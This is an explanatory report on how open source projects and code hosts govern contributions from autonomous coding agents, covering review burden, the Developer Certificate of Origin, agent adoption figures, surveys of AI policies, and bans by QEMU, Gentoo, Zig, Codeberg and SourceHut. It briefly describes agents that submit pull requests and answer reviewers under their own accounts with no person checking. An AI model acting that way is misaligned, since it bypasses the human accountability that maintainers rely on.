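# How open source projects govern contributions from autonomous coding agents

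## How outside changes enter a project, and what coding agents altered

Open source licences let anyone read, change and share the code. Many open source projects also accept changes from outsiders, including people nobody in the project has met. Maintainers, who are often unpaid, review each change and decide whether to accept it. Since 2025, many proposed changes have come from coding agents, which are AI systems that can read a codebase, edit it, run tools such as the test suite and submit the result, sometimes with nobody watching. Hundreds of projects have responded with AI policies, written rules on how contributors may use generative AI, and these policies contradict one another. Much of the disagreement stems from how changes entered a project before agents existed and what everyone involved could then assume.

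### The path of a small bug fix

Suppose a photo-sorting program crashes whenever a file name contains an accented letter. A user who hits the crash opens an issue, a public report in the project's tracker, and describes what she did and what happened. Someone on the project has to read the report, try to reproduce the crash and decide whether the program is at fault. Large projects such as Mozilla and GNOME built formal systems for this work because most incoming bug reports needed filtering, according to *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, a post by GitHub, one of the main code hosts (platforms that store projects and handle proposed changes).

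The user then decides to fix the crash herself. She has no permission to edit the project's code, so she makes a fork, which is her own copy, and works there. GitHub's *Contributing to a project* describes this as the standard route for people without direct access. So far the fix has taken only her own time. When it works, she opens a pull request, a proposal that the project adopt her change. She writes a title and description, and can tick a box that lets the maintainers edit her version directly, as GitHub's *Creating a pull request from a fork* explains.

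Next, a server builds the program with her change and runs the project's automated tests. This takes computer time but very little human attention. If the tests pass, they show that the change compiles and breaks nothing they cover, but not whether the fix is in the right place or whether the same fault remains in three other functions.

To review an outside change, a maintainer has to read the code. Reviewers consider whether the change is correct, how it fits the program's architecture, how well the tests cover it and how hard it will be to maintain (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026, *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*). The maintainer sends questions to the author, who revises the change, and then the maintainer reads it again. Cro, who works at the foundation behind the Zig programming language, writes in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026) that maintainers could often write a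 change themselves with less effort than it takes to bring an outsider's version up to standard.

Finally, a maintainer with write access either merges the pull request, accepting it into the project's code, or closes it. Only maintainers can do this, and they are not obliged to accept any change. After a merge, the project has to maintain the code, although Zig expects contributors to answer for their changes for a while. The Linux kernel follows much the same process by e-mail, with patches sent to mailing lists instead of pull requests.

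Maintainers therefore control which changes get in. By default, though, anyone with an account can open a pull request, and each one needs a maintainer's time.

### Why projects took work from strangers

Maintainers could cope with outside contributions because submitting one took effort. According to GitHub, a would-be contributor in the mailing-list era had to subscribe, learn the group's habits, format the patch correctly and explain why it mattered. None of this guaranteed good code, but most people who got that far had engaged with the project. The effort also kept out people whom projects would have liked to have, so projects tried to lower the barrier. This led to the pull request and the "good first issue" label, which marks easy tasks for newcomers.

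Before coding agents, a plausible change required somebody to find the right file and understand enough of it to edit it. Afroz and colleagues argue that this requirement helped limit the review burden. In *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, Wiles (2026), who sits on the Steering Council of the web framework Django, writes that effort was "a natural gating mechanism for issues and pull requests". People still sent in poor pull requests, and automated scanners produced waves of dubious security reports long before generative AI. But a pull request that looks careful now takes seconds to generate, while reviewing it takes as much effort as it always did.

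The filter explains how maintainers were able to review strangers' work, but not why they wanted to, when a first contribution often takes more effort to review than it is worth. Cro describes contributing as a repeated game, in which the project loses time on a newcomer's first pull request and hopes to gain it back from later ones, once the newcomer knows the code and the core team trusts them. He calls this contributor poker, after the advice to card players to play the person and not the cards. His examples of success at Zig include Ryan Liptak, whose work lets Zig users set the icon of a Windows program, and Frank Denis, who contributed to the cryptography library. Cro chose these two examples to support his case, and he doesn't say how often newcomers' later work makes up for the time spent on them. He also concedes that Zig now receives more pull requests than its core team has time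 for, so good ones have waited a long time for review.

The "onion model", which Afroz and colleagues summarise, describes how passive users become active users, then contributors of patches and eventually core developers. Projects need these new contributors to replace people who leave and the knowledge they take with them, but every contribution takes up limited maintainer time. *You can contribute if you* (2026) also describes this tension.

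The bet only works if reviewers can learn something about the author from a pull request. A clumsy patch used to show a reviewer what had confused the newcomer, and the reviewer could then explain it. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI has affected this in Google Summer of Code, which has paired newcomers with open source mentors since 2005. The researchers read the mentors' private mailing list from November 2022 to March 2026 and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators. One mentor had accepted an applicant because the proposal looked sound, then found that the person could not use Git, the standard tool for recording changes to code. Another organisation had long set tasks of varying difficulty to tell applicants apart. AI made the tasks less informative, so its mentors now need to meet people in person more often, which takes longer. Interviewees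 also saw benefits from AI, including help with onboarding and first-pass review. The researchers did not interview any newcomers, so the study provides better evidence of what mentors can no longer see than of what newcomers have learned.

### The Developer Certificate of Origin

A maintainer who merges a stranger's code also has to trust that the stranger had the right to contribute it. In the early 2000s, the SCO Group claimed that the Linux kernel contained its code without permission. The kernel's maintainers responded with the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that each contributor makes about each change. LinuxDevices' *Linux kernel hackers must now sign patches* (2004) reported its adoption that May. The maintainers wanted to make the trust among contributors explicit and record who had submitted each patch.

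The full text appears in the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)*, a guide to its use. The contributor certifies that at least one of these is true:

- she created the change, in whole or in part, and has the right to submit it under the project's licence;
- it builds on earlier work that, to the best of her knowledge, carries a suitable open source licence, and she has the right to submit it with her modifications;
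- someone who made the same certification gave it to her directly, and she has not modified it.

A contributor who signs off under the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) does not have to say which of its listed grounds gives her the right to submit the work. She also agrees that the record of her contribution, including her name and email address, is public and permanent. The DCO is a one-way assertion, not a contract or a licence, and its value depends on a person being accountable for it.

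The contributor makes the statement with a sign-off, a line in the description of the change that reads "Signed-off-by:" followed by a name and an e-mail address. Git adds the line if she commits with the `-s` option, and many projects run a bot that checks for a correctly formed sign-off before anyone merges the change. The bot cannot check whether anyone read the certificate or whether a human added the line, and a coding agent can use `-s` as easily as she can.

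*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) sets out three assumptions about patches: a patch has a human author who understands it, somebody can vouch for where it came from, and the contributor's effort justifies the reviewer's limited attention. Coding agents make all three less reliable at once.

### From AI help to unsupervised agents

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model running in a loop, with access to tools and a goal to complete. The goal can be the text of the issue about the crashing photo program. The model's first output might be a command to search the code for the function that reads file names. A surrounding program, the harness, runs the command, adds the result to the model's input and queries the model again. The loop continues through edits, compiler errors and failed tests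 until the model's output marks the task as complete. The agent can then record the change and open a pull request. The harness can pause for the developer's approval before each sensitive action, or the developer can set it to approve everything automatically.

One instruction to a coding agent can cover nearly every step that contributors used to do themselves. How much of the work contributors still do varies greatly, and policies often use the word "AI" for situations that have little in common.

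The user with the crashing program might ask a model to explain how the file reader handles accents. She might then write the fix with the model's help, test it and read every line. She can defend the change in review and may later contribute another. This is AI assistance, and the old arrangement still mostly works with it.

A contributor might give an issue to an agent, see that the tests pass and submit the result under her own name without reading it. The pull request then names a human author, but nobody has understood it. When reviewers ask about the change, the answers may also come from a model. Cro writes that Zig has received pull requests that looked fine, some with an explicit denial that the contributor had used a language model, until the follow-up discussion showed that the contributor was passing questions to a model and pasting back its mistakes. A mentor interviewed by Xing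 and colleagues asked contributors why they had made a change and received a generated answer.

An unsupervised agent can also take the place of a human contributor. It can pick up the issue, write the fix, submit it from its own account and reply to the reviewer, with no person checking each act. The person or organisation that set the agent running and gave it its accounts and instructions is its operator, who may never have looked at the photo program.

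Maintainers cannot reliably tell these cases apart. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, looked for traces of agents across more than 180 million repositories. Some agents work through a dedicated bot account and some leave a signature in the description of a change, but many edit code under the developer's own identity and leave no mark. For Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, a search for the bot account found 28,154 recorded changes in data up to October 2025. Adding a search for signatures brought the total to 850,157. A signature shows that an agent took part, but not whether anybody read the code.

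### How common coding agents are

By early 2026, coding agents had reached close to 30% of projects on GitHub and 76% of new ones, according to Robbes and colleagues, who look for traces that agents leave in a project, such as configuration files, lines that credit an agent as co-author, and pull requests from known agent accounts. Both figures recur in discussions of the subject, and Hora and colleagues repeat them.

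The 30% figure rounds up the top of the range that Robbes and colleagues estimated for adoption, 22.20% to 28.66%, in a sample of 128,018 projects on 21 February 2026. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), by the same group, put adoption at 15% to 19% in mid-October 2025. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis in early April, when the range for the older projects had risen to between 26.46% and 32.89%. For 12,794 projects created after 29 August 2025, it was 71.83% to 76.15%.

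The lower of the two figures for new projects counts only those with a visible trace of agent use. Of these, 7,680 had agent files or entries telling Git to ignore such files, and another 1,510 had agent-marked changes but no files. The upper figure adjusts for projects missed by the search for marked changes. Only 73.23% of the 7,680 projects also had such changes, so the search evidently misses about a quarter of projects that use agents. Dividing 1,510 by 0.7323 gives an estimate of roughly 2,062 projects that use agents but have no files. Adding the 7,680 brings the total to 76.15% of the sample.

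The 76% covers only new repositories with at least 10 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity), 100 recorded changes and 5,000 lines of code. It may be too high for new repositories in general, because a project a few months old may have reached that size by using agents. Other evidence suggests the figure is too low. The median change that the method classed as human-written added 10 lines in the older projects and 29 in the new ones. Robbes and colleagues consider such a jump in human output implausible and suspect that much of the increase comes from unmarked agent work.

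*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) has a more recent count, which covers only AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, the files in which projects write instructions for agents. On 16 October 2026, 26.3% of 22,854 active GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars had one or both files, as did 59.6% of the 89 most-starred. The nearest comparison is the 12.29% of older projects that had agent files in April, but Zarzycki's repositories are more popular, so the difference is not all growth.

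All of these figures measure agent use inside projects, and a maintainer who runs an agent on her own code leaves the same traces as an outsider who submits an agent's output. Only a rough estimate is available for pull requests. In figures dated 1 December, Amplifying (2026), which publishes a daily index of agent activity, found a visible agent mark on 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on GitHub. The sample is small, includes pull requests from insiders as well as outsiders, and misses every agent that leaves no mark.

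The dispute over coding agents is about pull requests from outside, which someone other than the contributor has to review. A maintainer who uses an agent on her own project spends her own time on the result. The effort a contributor put into a change used to justify asking a maintainer to review it, and projects seldom had to say how much effort was enough. Now they have to say what a person must do before asking a volunteer to review a machine's work. Some projects refuse generated code no matter what the contributor has done. Others require a named person who has understood the change and will answer for it. Some consider only whether the result is good, and a few run their own agents and accept no outside changes.

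## What the written policies say

Few popular open source projects have an AI policy. Hora and colleagues found rules on contributors' use of AI in 245 (12%) of the 2,000 most-starred GitHub repositories that met a minimum level of activity. Thirty-three repositories had a dedicated file such as `AI_POLICY.md`. Of 1,428 general contribution guides, 317 mentioned AI and 228 contained rules for contributors. Among agent instruction files, they read only the 118 that contained the word "policy" and found rules in 34. Some repositories had rules in more than one place. The true share is probably a little above 12%, since the search could miss projects that keep their rules on a website or word them differently.

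The policies that exist are recent. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025), which drew on a sample of more than 250,000 repositories, analysed 13 documents with rules or guidelines on AI. By August 2026, Hora and colleagues had collected 281 policies, the 245 from their search and 36 added from well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel, the Apache Software Foundation and Zig.

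### Permission with conditions

The three researchers divided the 281 policies among themselves and classified each on six points. As a check, two of them independently classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 162 of 180 labels. Three of the six points concern what contributors may use AI for:

| Use of AI | Permitted or encouraged | Forbidden | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code contributions | 234 (83.3%) | 42 (14.9%) | 5 (1.8%) |
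| Communication | 41 (14.6%) | 78 (27.8%) | 162 (57.7%) |
| Issues, bugs and security | 47 (16.7%) | 41 (14.6%) | 193 (68.7%) |

Of the 234 policies in the first cell, 214 permit AI and 20 encourage it. Another 15 policies forbid AI for any kind of contribution.

Projects are stricter about conversation than about code. Nearly twice as many policies forbid generated text in comments, discussions and reviews as forbid generated code, so at least 36 projects ban the text but not the code. Vector, a tool for collecting and routing logs, encourages contributors to use AI tools but asks them to "keep conversations human". *You can contribute if you* found a similar split over bug reports. NumPy, SciPy and several other Python projects accept AI-assisted code if the contributor discloses it, but don't accept issue descriptions written by AI. Tests can expose some bad code, but somebody has to spend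 time trying to reproduce a reported bug to find out that it doesn't exist.

The other three points are conditions on the contributor. Hora and colleagues found that 189 policies (67.3%) require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, understanding or testing the work. Contributors must disclose AI use under 137 policies (48.8%), and 122 (43.4%) make the human contributor accountable for the submission.

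The three percentages are shares of all 281 policies, including the ones that forbid generated code, so they do not directly show how many permissive projects attach conditions. However, at least 142 of the 234 permissive policies (61%) demand high human involvement. This minimum assumes that the 189 policies demanding it include all 42 that forbid generated code and all five that give no guidance on code.

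Many policies do not address one or more of these points, which is different from waiving them. No policy in the sample frees contributors from accountability, although 159 do not mention it. Thirteen state that contributors need not disclose AI use, and 131 give no guidance on disclosure. An AI policy can be a single sentence in a contribution guide or a page of detailed duties. The most common combination of topics, found in 35 policies, is code, human involvement, disclosure and accountability, followed by code alone, found in 29.

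### How many policies exclude unsupervised agents

Hora and colleagues also recorded what projects do about AI slop, the maintainers' term for low-value generated submissions that take more effort to review than they are worth. They counted 188 countermeasures, of which 26, or 13.8%, were bans on autonomous agents. This is a share of countermeasures, not of projects, and one policy can contain several countermeasures. For example, Oxc, a set of JavaScript tools, both closes low-quality pull requests and bans people who keep sending them, so it accounts for two countermeasures. If the 26 bans come from 26 different policies, 9.3% of the 281 policies ban autonomous agents. The most common countermeasure, closing pull requests with little or no review, accounts for 48.4% of countermeasures but appears in at most 32% of policies.

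The 9% figure, however, is far too low an estimate of how many projects exclude unsupervised agents. If a person must understand and test a change before submitting it, an agent whose operator never looks at the change cannot comply. The 189 policies that require a high level of human involvement therefore exclude unsupervised agents in effect, even if they don't mention agents. Hora and colleagues placed only three policies in the "low" category, reserved for projects that permit full automation, and six in the middle category. The remaining 83 give no guidance on human involvement, though some may exclude agents by forbidding generated code altogether.

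Policies that exclude agents only by implication can cause problems when an agent submits a contribution. Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, compared the policies of six organisations and found that only two, the compiler project LLVM and the Python plotting library matplotlib, explicitly addressed autonomous agents. In February 2026 the same agent account sent pull requests to matplotlib and to SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Matplotlib already banned autonomous contributions, and a maintainer closed the pull request under that rule. SymPy already required contributors to understand AI-generated code, but someone pointed out on its mailing list that the policy assumed "that a human is operating and is responsible for the contribution". Manita opened an issue about the gap and a pull request to amend the policy to cover agents. By 7 May, SymPy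 had closed his pull request without merging it, and the issue was still unresolved.

SymPy's rule arguably excluded the agent's pull request, since nobody had shown that they understood the changes. But the rule placed a duty on a human contributor, and the maintainers could not see whether there was one. Under an explicit ban, they would not have to work out who, if anyone, had failed to comply.

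### Why the surveys give different shares

Prohibitions make up 14.9% of the policies in Hora and colleagues' sample and a larger share in other collections, up to 36%. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers found the policies and what they counted as a prohibition.

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, studied 67 projects, using the texts in force in February 2026. They classified each project by the problem that its maintainers seemed to be trying to solve, and arrived at three orientations:

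- **Accountability (40 projects).** Contributors may use AI, but under AI-specific rules on matters such as disclosure, testing and human responsibility. CloudNativePG, which manages databases, does not accept "The AI generated it" as an answer to a reviewer's question.
- **Prohibition (14 projects).** Maintainers refuse certain kinds of generated work at the door, without considering whether a particular change is any good. The machine emulator QEMU declines anything believed to include or derive from AI-generated content.
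- **Quality-first (13 projects).** Maintainers rely on the standards they already apply to every contribution. Oh My Zsh, a framework for configuring the command line, declares no interest in "policing tooling".

Yang and colleagues assigned each of the 67 projects a dominant orientation, but 23 had substantial elements of another. Most of the coders' disagreements were over whether a project belonged under accountability or quality-first. The paper illustrates the distinction with llama.cpp, a program for running language models, and the file-transfer tool curl. The maintainers of llama.cpp accept AI help only if the contributor discloses it, whereas curl's apply the same licensing and quality obligations with or without AI. Besides the 14 prohibitionist projects, 43% of the accountability projects exclude some class of AI input, such as pull requests generated entirely by a model or security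 reports that nobody has verified.

Fourteen of the 67 projects (21%) have prohibitions, but this share is not an estimate of how common prohibitions are. Yang and colleagues began with the 800 most-starred repositories, removed those that were not software, and found 37 projects with explicit rules on AI contributions. They then read the discussions in which those projects had adopted or changed their rules, followed references to other policies, and added 30 more projects that qualified. They stopped when new links turned up no more qualifying projects and new cases no longer added categories. This method was more likely to pick up policies that people often cite, and strict or unusual policies may well attract more citations. It is a sensible way to find the range of positions, which was their aim, and they state that they did not set out to estimate prevalence.

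In *You can contribute if you*, the share of projects that prohibit AI depends heavily on the sample. The study combined two sets of policies. The first was 118 policies that *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found in the 1,000 most-starred repositories. The second was a community-curated list of 106 projects, compiled with the debate over AI contributions in mind, of which 36% prohibited AI. After removing 15 duplicates, the combined set had 209 projects, of which 42 (20%) prohibited AI.

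The share of policies counted as allowing AI also depends on the categories used. Hora and Robbes had counted 78% of their 118 policies as allowing it. *You can contribute if you* examined the same set with a scheme that separates "regulated" from "permitted", and reported that 69% allowed it. The nine-point gap could exist even if no project changed its policy.

Lists compiled by hand can also give a misleading impression of how many projects have rules at all. *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, a survey by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, covers 87 organisations and found formal policies at 72 of them (83%), compared with 12% of popular repositories. But RedMonk was looking for policies, and its list grew from 32 organisations to 70 partly because readers suggested more. RedMonk acknowledges that the list is incomplete. As in the academic surveys, most of the organisations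 with a formal policy permit AI assistance, and few policies deal with autonomous agents. RedMonk also noted that bans, at first concentrated in system software such as Gentoo and NetBSD, had spread to desktop applications and game engines.

Open Source Says No, a website that tracks bans, listed 22 projects on 11 November 2026. By August, Hora and colleagues had already found 42 policies that forbid generated code, so the list is far from complete. It is more useful as a source of wording, because each entry quotes the project's rule and gives the date it was last checked. The rules vary even among projects marked "Banned". The stb project, which maintains a set of C libraries, refuses even bug reports that AI has analysed. The rule for pdfcpu, a PDF tool, bans work created "substantially" by AI, which leaves room for minor help. The list also includes a directory of add-ons for Anthropic's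 Claude. The directory's maintainers stopped accepting AI-assisted pull requests because they were receiving too many.

### How the rules have changed

Projects are still revising these rules. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 dedicated AI policy files from the 10,000 most-starred active repositories. Eight dated from 2025 and 84 from 2026, and projects had already changed 51% of them at least once. DebOps, a project for managing Debian servers, drafted its policy in July, put it into force on 1 September and changed it again on 17 September, by which time it had reached version 0.3.2 (DebOps, 2026).

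A revision can be as small as a corrected typo, so the 51% does not mean that half of these projects changed their position. The 92 files had 196 recorded changes, including their creation, but only 31 changes had a description that clearly explained the reason. Of these 31, eight concerned quality controls, seven concerned disclosure, and only three restricted the use of AI. Two of those three had the same description, a ban on AI for issues that were labelled as easy and came with instructions. The median length of the revised files rose from 45 lines to 50. As far as the descriptions show, maintainers were mostly adding detail to a position they already held.

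A few projects have reversed their position, some to allow AI contributions and others to prohibit them. NetBox, which network engineers use to document their equipment, once prohibited AI-generated pull requests but replaced the ban with instructions for the agents themselves. Hora and colleagues cite the change, which its author described as "Remove prohibition on AI-generated PRs and add guidance to AGENTS.md". To limit the load on reviewers, another revision of NetBox's contribution guide set a limit of three open pull requests for each community contributor.

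The search engine Meilisearch seems to have gone the other way. Its contribution guide, as recorded by Hora and colleagues in August 2026, required contributors to disclose any use of generative AI. By 11 November, according to Open Source Says No, the guide banned generated content in external contributions, including code, tests, documentation and comments. The reason for the change isn't clear from the two versions. The ban applies only to outsiders, so Meilisearch's own developers can presumably still use AI. It may also not apply to the organisation's other repositories. An undated copy of Meilisearch's *Contributing*, the guide for its JavaScript client, allows AI help if the contributor mentions it and has checked the result.

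The figures from the two surveys that Hora and Robbes worked on are too different in kind to show an overall direction. The share of policies that allow AI was 78% in the first, published in May 2026, and 83.3% in the second, published in September. Hora and colleagues compare the two and conclude that the early trend "does not suggest a move toward restriction", but the comparison doesn't support even that limited claim.

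The first survey's alternative to allowing AI was "discouraged", while the second's was "forbidden". The "discouraged" group included Mastodon, the social network software, whose maintainers "generally do not encourage" AI-assisted contributions. A project that discourages AI without forbidding it could therefore move from the negative group to the permissive one without changing its policy. The second survey also covered twice as many repositories, added 36 policies by hand and searched agent instruction files, which the first had not. Projects that write instructions for agents are probably more favourable to AI than average. The gap is also small for samples of this size. Two independent random samples of 118 and 281 policies would show a gap at least this large more than one time in five, even if the underlying share had stayed the same.

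To detect a trend, researchers would have to classify the same projects by the same criteria at two dates. In such a study, NetBox would count as having moved towards permission and Meilisearch towards refusal.

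## Projects and code hosts that refuse generated code

The 42 policies that forbid generated code differ in scope. Some cover only code or text that a model produced, while others cover anything a contributor made with a model's help, even if she rewrote every line. The user who fixed the photo-sorting program could ask a model how the file reader handles accents and still send her patch to the emulator QEMU, as long as the patch contained none of the model's output. The same patch might violate the broader ban at Gentoo, a Linux distribution.

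### What the bans cover

Gentoo's council approved its ban unanimously on 14 April 2024. The motion, quoted in full in *AI policy approved* (Górny, 2024), forbids any content "created with the assistance of" AI tools that process natural language. It covers more than code and lists no exceptions. The council can revisit it if someone makes the case for a tool that poses no copyright, ethical or quality concerns. In July 2026, Matthias Geiger drew on the policy for a proposed ban in Debian, another Linux distribution.

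NetBSD, a Unix-like operating system, already told its developers not to commit "tainted" code, which broadly means code the project may have no right to distribute. A developer who wants to commit someone else's work has to ask whether that person was the sole author and copied nothing. In May 2024 a developer added a sentence on AI to this rule, according to the bug-tracker exchange *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024). Code from a large language model "is presumed to be tainted code", and nobody may commit it without prior written approval from the core team. This fits the older rule, since a model can't vouch for its sources as a human author can. The presumption covers code but not bug reports or discussion. Yang and colleagues found it in force in February 2026. The makers of the video game Veloren have adopted nearly the same sentence, but theirs also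 covers art, documentation and translations.

QEMU's ban dates from June 2025. *docs/devel* (Bonzini, 2026), a later proposal to relax the ban, reproduces its text. Maintainers decline any contribution that they know or suspect contains AI-generated material. Contributors may still use AI to research programming interfaces, analyse code or debug, if they keep the output out of their patches. They can also ask the mailing list for an exception for a particular tool and purpose. In *docs/code-provenance*, Bonzini cautioned that an exception means only that the project is comfortable with an argument that a reasonable contributor could make, not that the copyright problem is solved.

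Servo, a browser engine, refuses content from large language models "or other probabilistic tools" in code, documentation and issues. The Zig programming language has the rule "No LLMs for patches / pull requests" and extends the ban to issues. Open Source Says No last checked the rules of QEMU, Servo and Zig on 12 October 2026, when all three bans were still in place.

More projects are starting to refuse generated code. In October 2026 the developers of COSMIC, a Linux desktop from the computer maker System76, began requiring contributors to confirm that their pull requests contain no generated code, comments or descriptions, according to Linuxiac's *COSMIC Stops Accepting LLM-Generated Content in Pull Requests* (2026).

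Some of these bans also apply to maintainers. The developers of OkHttp, a library for making web requests, say they don't use generative tools in its source code or documentation, whereas Meilisearch's ban applies only to outside contributors. Whether it makes more sense to include maintainers depends on the reason for the ban.

### Uncertain rights

QEMU's maintainers based their ban on the DCO, in which a contributor certifies their right to submit the code. They could not see how anyone could truthfully certify the origin of a model's output, because training data often includes material under restrictive terms. Even a model trained only on open source code would have learned from work under many licences, some of them incompatible with QEMU's. Lawyers dispute how serious this risk is, but the maintainers refused the code without settling the dispute because they decided that the project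 could not accept the consequences of being wrong.

This reason applies equally to maintainers and strangers, because maintainers know no more than anyone else about where a model's output came from. It is also the reason most open to revision, and the QEMU project expected its policy to change as the tools matured and the law became clearer.

In May 2026 Bonzini proposed such a change. He argued that the legal concern remained but the balance of risk had shifted, since projects that accepted AI-assisted code had not run into serious legal trouble. His proposal would allow generated content where the project could easily remove it later:

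- mechanical changes;
- bug fixes of up to 20 lines, not counting tests;
- documentation and code comments;
- tests.

For anything else, a contributor would need to approach a maintainer first. She would also have to add a commit trailer, a labelled line at the end of the commit message, to record what she had used AI for.

Peter Maydell, who took part in the review, agreed with most of this but objected to giving maintainers discretion. He argued that a maintainer could reasonably volunteer her own time for a generated patch, but that if the purpose is to limit the damage from code QEMU may have to remove, the restriction should apply across the whole project. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might judge some code to be so specific to QEMU that accidental copying was very unlikely. Bonzini gave the example of adjusting QEMU code while the matching Linux kernel interface was still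 changing, when a person had already supplied the design.

Maydell was also unenthusiastic about generated documentation. He wrote that code at least has to compile and pass tests, while only human readers check documentation. Documentation should also record what the developers intended, and a model that derives it from the code can describe only what the code does. Tsirkin, however, welcomed the help AI gives non-native English speakers. The old ban still appeared in the October check, so the proposal had apparently not replaced it by then.

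### Review time and future maintainers

One of Gentoo's stated reasons is that generated contributions create work for other people. Its policy, as quoted by a commenter in *Gentoo AI Policy* (2025), says that language models can help a careful user. But Gentoo's developers didn't think they could rely on contributors to be careful, and feared that generated work would require "an unfair human effort" from the people who had to find the mistakes.

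The same problem arises with bug reports. According to Yang and colleagues, Zig's maintainers complained that GitHub's Copilot turned users' simple explanations of a bug into several paragraphs with no interesting details and some false information. A maintainer then has to work out what the user originally saw.

Concern for reviewers' time justifies a ban on strangers' generated code more easily than a ban on everyone's. If a maintainer uses a model on code she knows well, she bears most of the burden herself. A project can also protect reviewers' time without a ban by limiting the number of open pull requests, as NetBox does. The main argument for refusing all generated code is that a simple rule saves maintainers from reading each submission to find out whether its author took care.

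Zig's team also refuses generated code because of what Cro calls "contributor poker", the bet that time spent on newcomers will benefit the project later. A generated patch undermines that bet even if the code is good, because the reviewer is no longer helping someone learn the project.

*Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026), from the Godot Foundation, which makes the game engine Godot, calls AI contributions demoralising for reviewers. Reviewing is tedious, but reviewers generally find it rewarding because they feel they are teaching someone who may later maintain or review code. If their feedback goes to a machine, they find it much harder to justify giving up their free time. The foundation admits that Godot was short of reviewers before AI and had "successfully ignored" the problem.

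This objection would still apply if models improved, so it is the most durable practical reason for a ban. However, it gives no reason to stop an established contributor from using AI, since the project has already won its bet on that person. It also assumes that newcomers who use AI learn too little to become maintainers. Cro and the Godot Foundation report reviewers' experiences, but neither has followed a group of newcomers to see who stays.

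### The ethical argument

Many opponents of generated code would object even if it were legally safe and easy to review. They argue that AI companies trained on free software and other people's writing without respecting the licences, that data centres consume too much energy, and that the industry harms workers. In the forum thread *(Sorry to bring up a contentious topic) KDE & AI/LLM policy*, one participant asked the KDE desktop project to ban every kind of generated work, partly in solidarity with writers, artists and journalists. The participant accepted that some contributors would lie about using AI, but wanted KDE to take a stand anyway.

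Others in the thread disagreed. One argued that the harms come from particular companies and how they run their data centres, and have little to do with a small model on a contributor's own computer. The same person pointed out that KDE accepts patches written on Windows despite objections to Microsoft's conduct. A ban would also fall hardest on contributors who use AI to write clearer English or find their way around unfamiliar code. Another participant thought that an ethical position belonged in KDE's manifesto or code of conduct, because unenforceable rules weaken respect for rules in general.

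Debian developer Holger Levsen addressed the comparison between language models and other harmful activities in a proposal to the project. He argued that if others are damaging the climate and won't stop, that is a reason to do more to make up for it. He condemned the use of language models but not the people who use them, and he asked contributors to avoid the tools "where practical" but did not forbid them.

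The energy argument is a weaker reason to ban generated contributions than to avoid AI altogether. If one project turns contributors away, they can use the same model for another, so a single ban probably has little effect on electricity demand. The objection to how companies gathered their training data doesn't depend on whether a ban has any effect. Someone who believes that a model was built on exploitation can decline to benefit from it, much as a person might refuse stolen goods without expecting to stop theft.

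Projects often keep wider objections to language models out of their policies. In *Tightening AI submission policy?*, a June 2026 discussion among developers of the mapping program QGIS, Troxel (2026) distinguished these objections from the effects of generated pull requests on the project, such as review burden and unclear licensing. Rouault (2026) replied that people would see the wider objections as political, and that the project generally tried to avoid divisive topics. Supporters of a policy may therefore have reasons beyond the technical ones published in it. In a later proposal, *Add QEP428*, nyalldawson sought to change QGIS's policy to a strict "NOT ALLOWED".

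### Codeberg and SourceHut

A project's ban on generated code applies to what that project merges, while a code host's ban also affects projects whose maintainers are happy with the code and may never have asked anyone else to review it.

The German non-profit association that runs Codeberg put two motions on AI to its members in July 2026. One committed the association not to train AI on its users' code or data. The other changed the terms of use to prohibit projects that consist mostly of generated code, and passed by 358 votes to 144, with 14 abstentions. Codeberg said about half of its active members voted. The new clause lists Claude and OpenAI's Codex as examples of the tools it covers, according to It's FOSS's *Codeberg Has Drawn a Hard Line on Use of AI*.

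Codeberg's staff complain that many such projects have one developer and almost no users, yet use at least as much storage and automated testing as the host's largest community projects. Donations pay for those resources, and hardware has become expensive, with a type of drive that once cost Codeberg €700 now costing €3,700. Codeberg also argues that generated software weakens collaboration, because people make single-use programs for themselves instead of improving shared ones.

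The terms give no percentage for "mostly". Instead, Codeberg published informal guidelines with three groups of cases:

- **Unlikely to be affected:** projects with an active community, projects with a significant history from before language models, and projects that accepted some generated contributions but otherwise make no heavy use of AI.
- **Discouraged but probably tolerated:** small experiments that use few resources, and custom scripts that would be unlikely to find a community anyway.
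- **Possibly unwelcome:** projects that agents create "in autonomous ways", projects that people write and maintain with heavy use of AI, projects that consume far more resources than their members' handmade work could, and projects closely tied to AI tools. The group also includes users who send generated contributions to projects that forbid them.

The last of these cases gives some support to projects such as Zig, which hosts its code on Codeberg. Codeberg's moderators don't plan to scan repositories or delete projects in bulk, and they have told people in the third group that they don't have to leave right away. Even a project that an agent built by itself may therefore be able to stay.

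SourceHut, a smaller host that organises much of its work around e-mail, went further in August. Its staff consulted users, found broad support for restrictions and made the decision themselves. From 10 September, the terms for new projects prohibit "original content written with or which facilitates" the use of generative AI. The ban covers source code, artwork, tickets and e-mails, even if AI only assisted with them. It also covers software with generative AI features.

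The word "original" in SourceHut's rule allows for mirrors. SourceHut says a Linux developer can keep a personal copy of the kernel there and prepare patches in it, even though the kernel contains AI-assisted code. The Linux project could not make SourceHut its main home. Developers may also ask a model questions or have it review their work in private, as long as they themselves write what they upload. SourceHut discourages this private use but doesn't forbid it.

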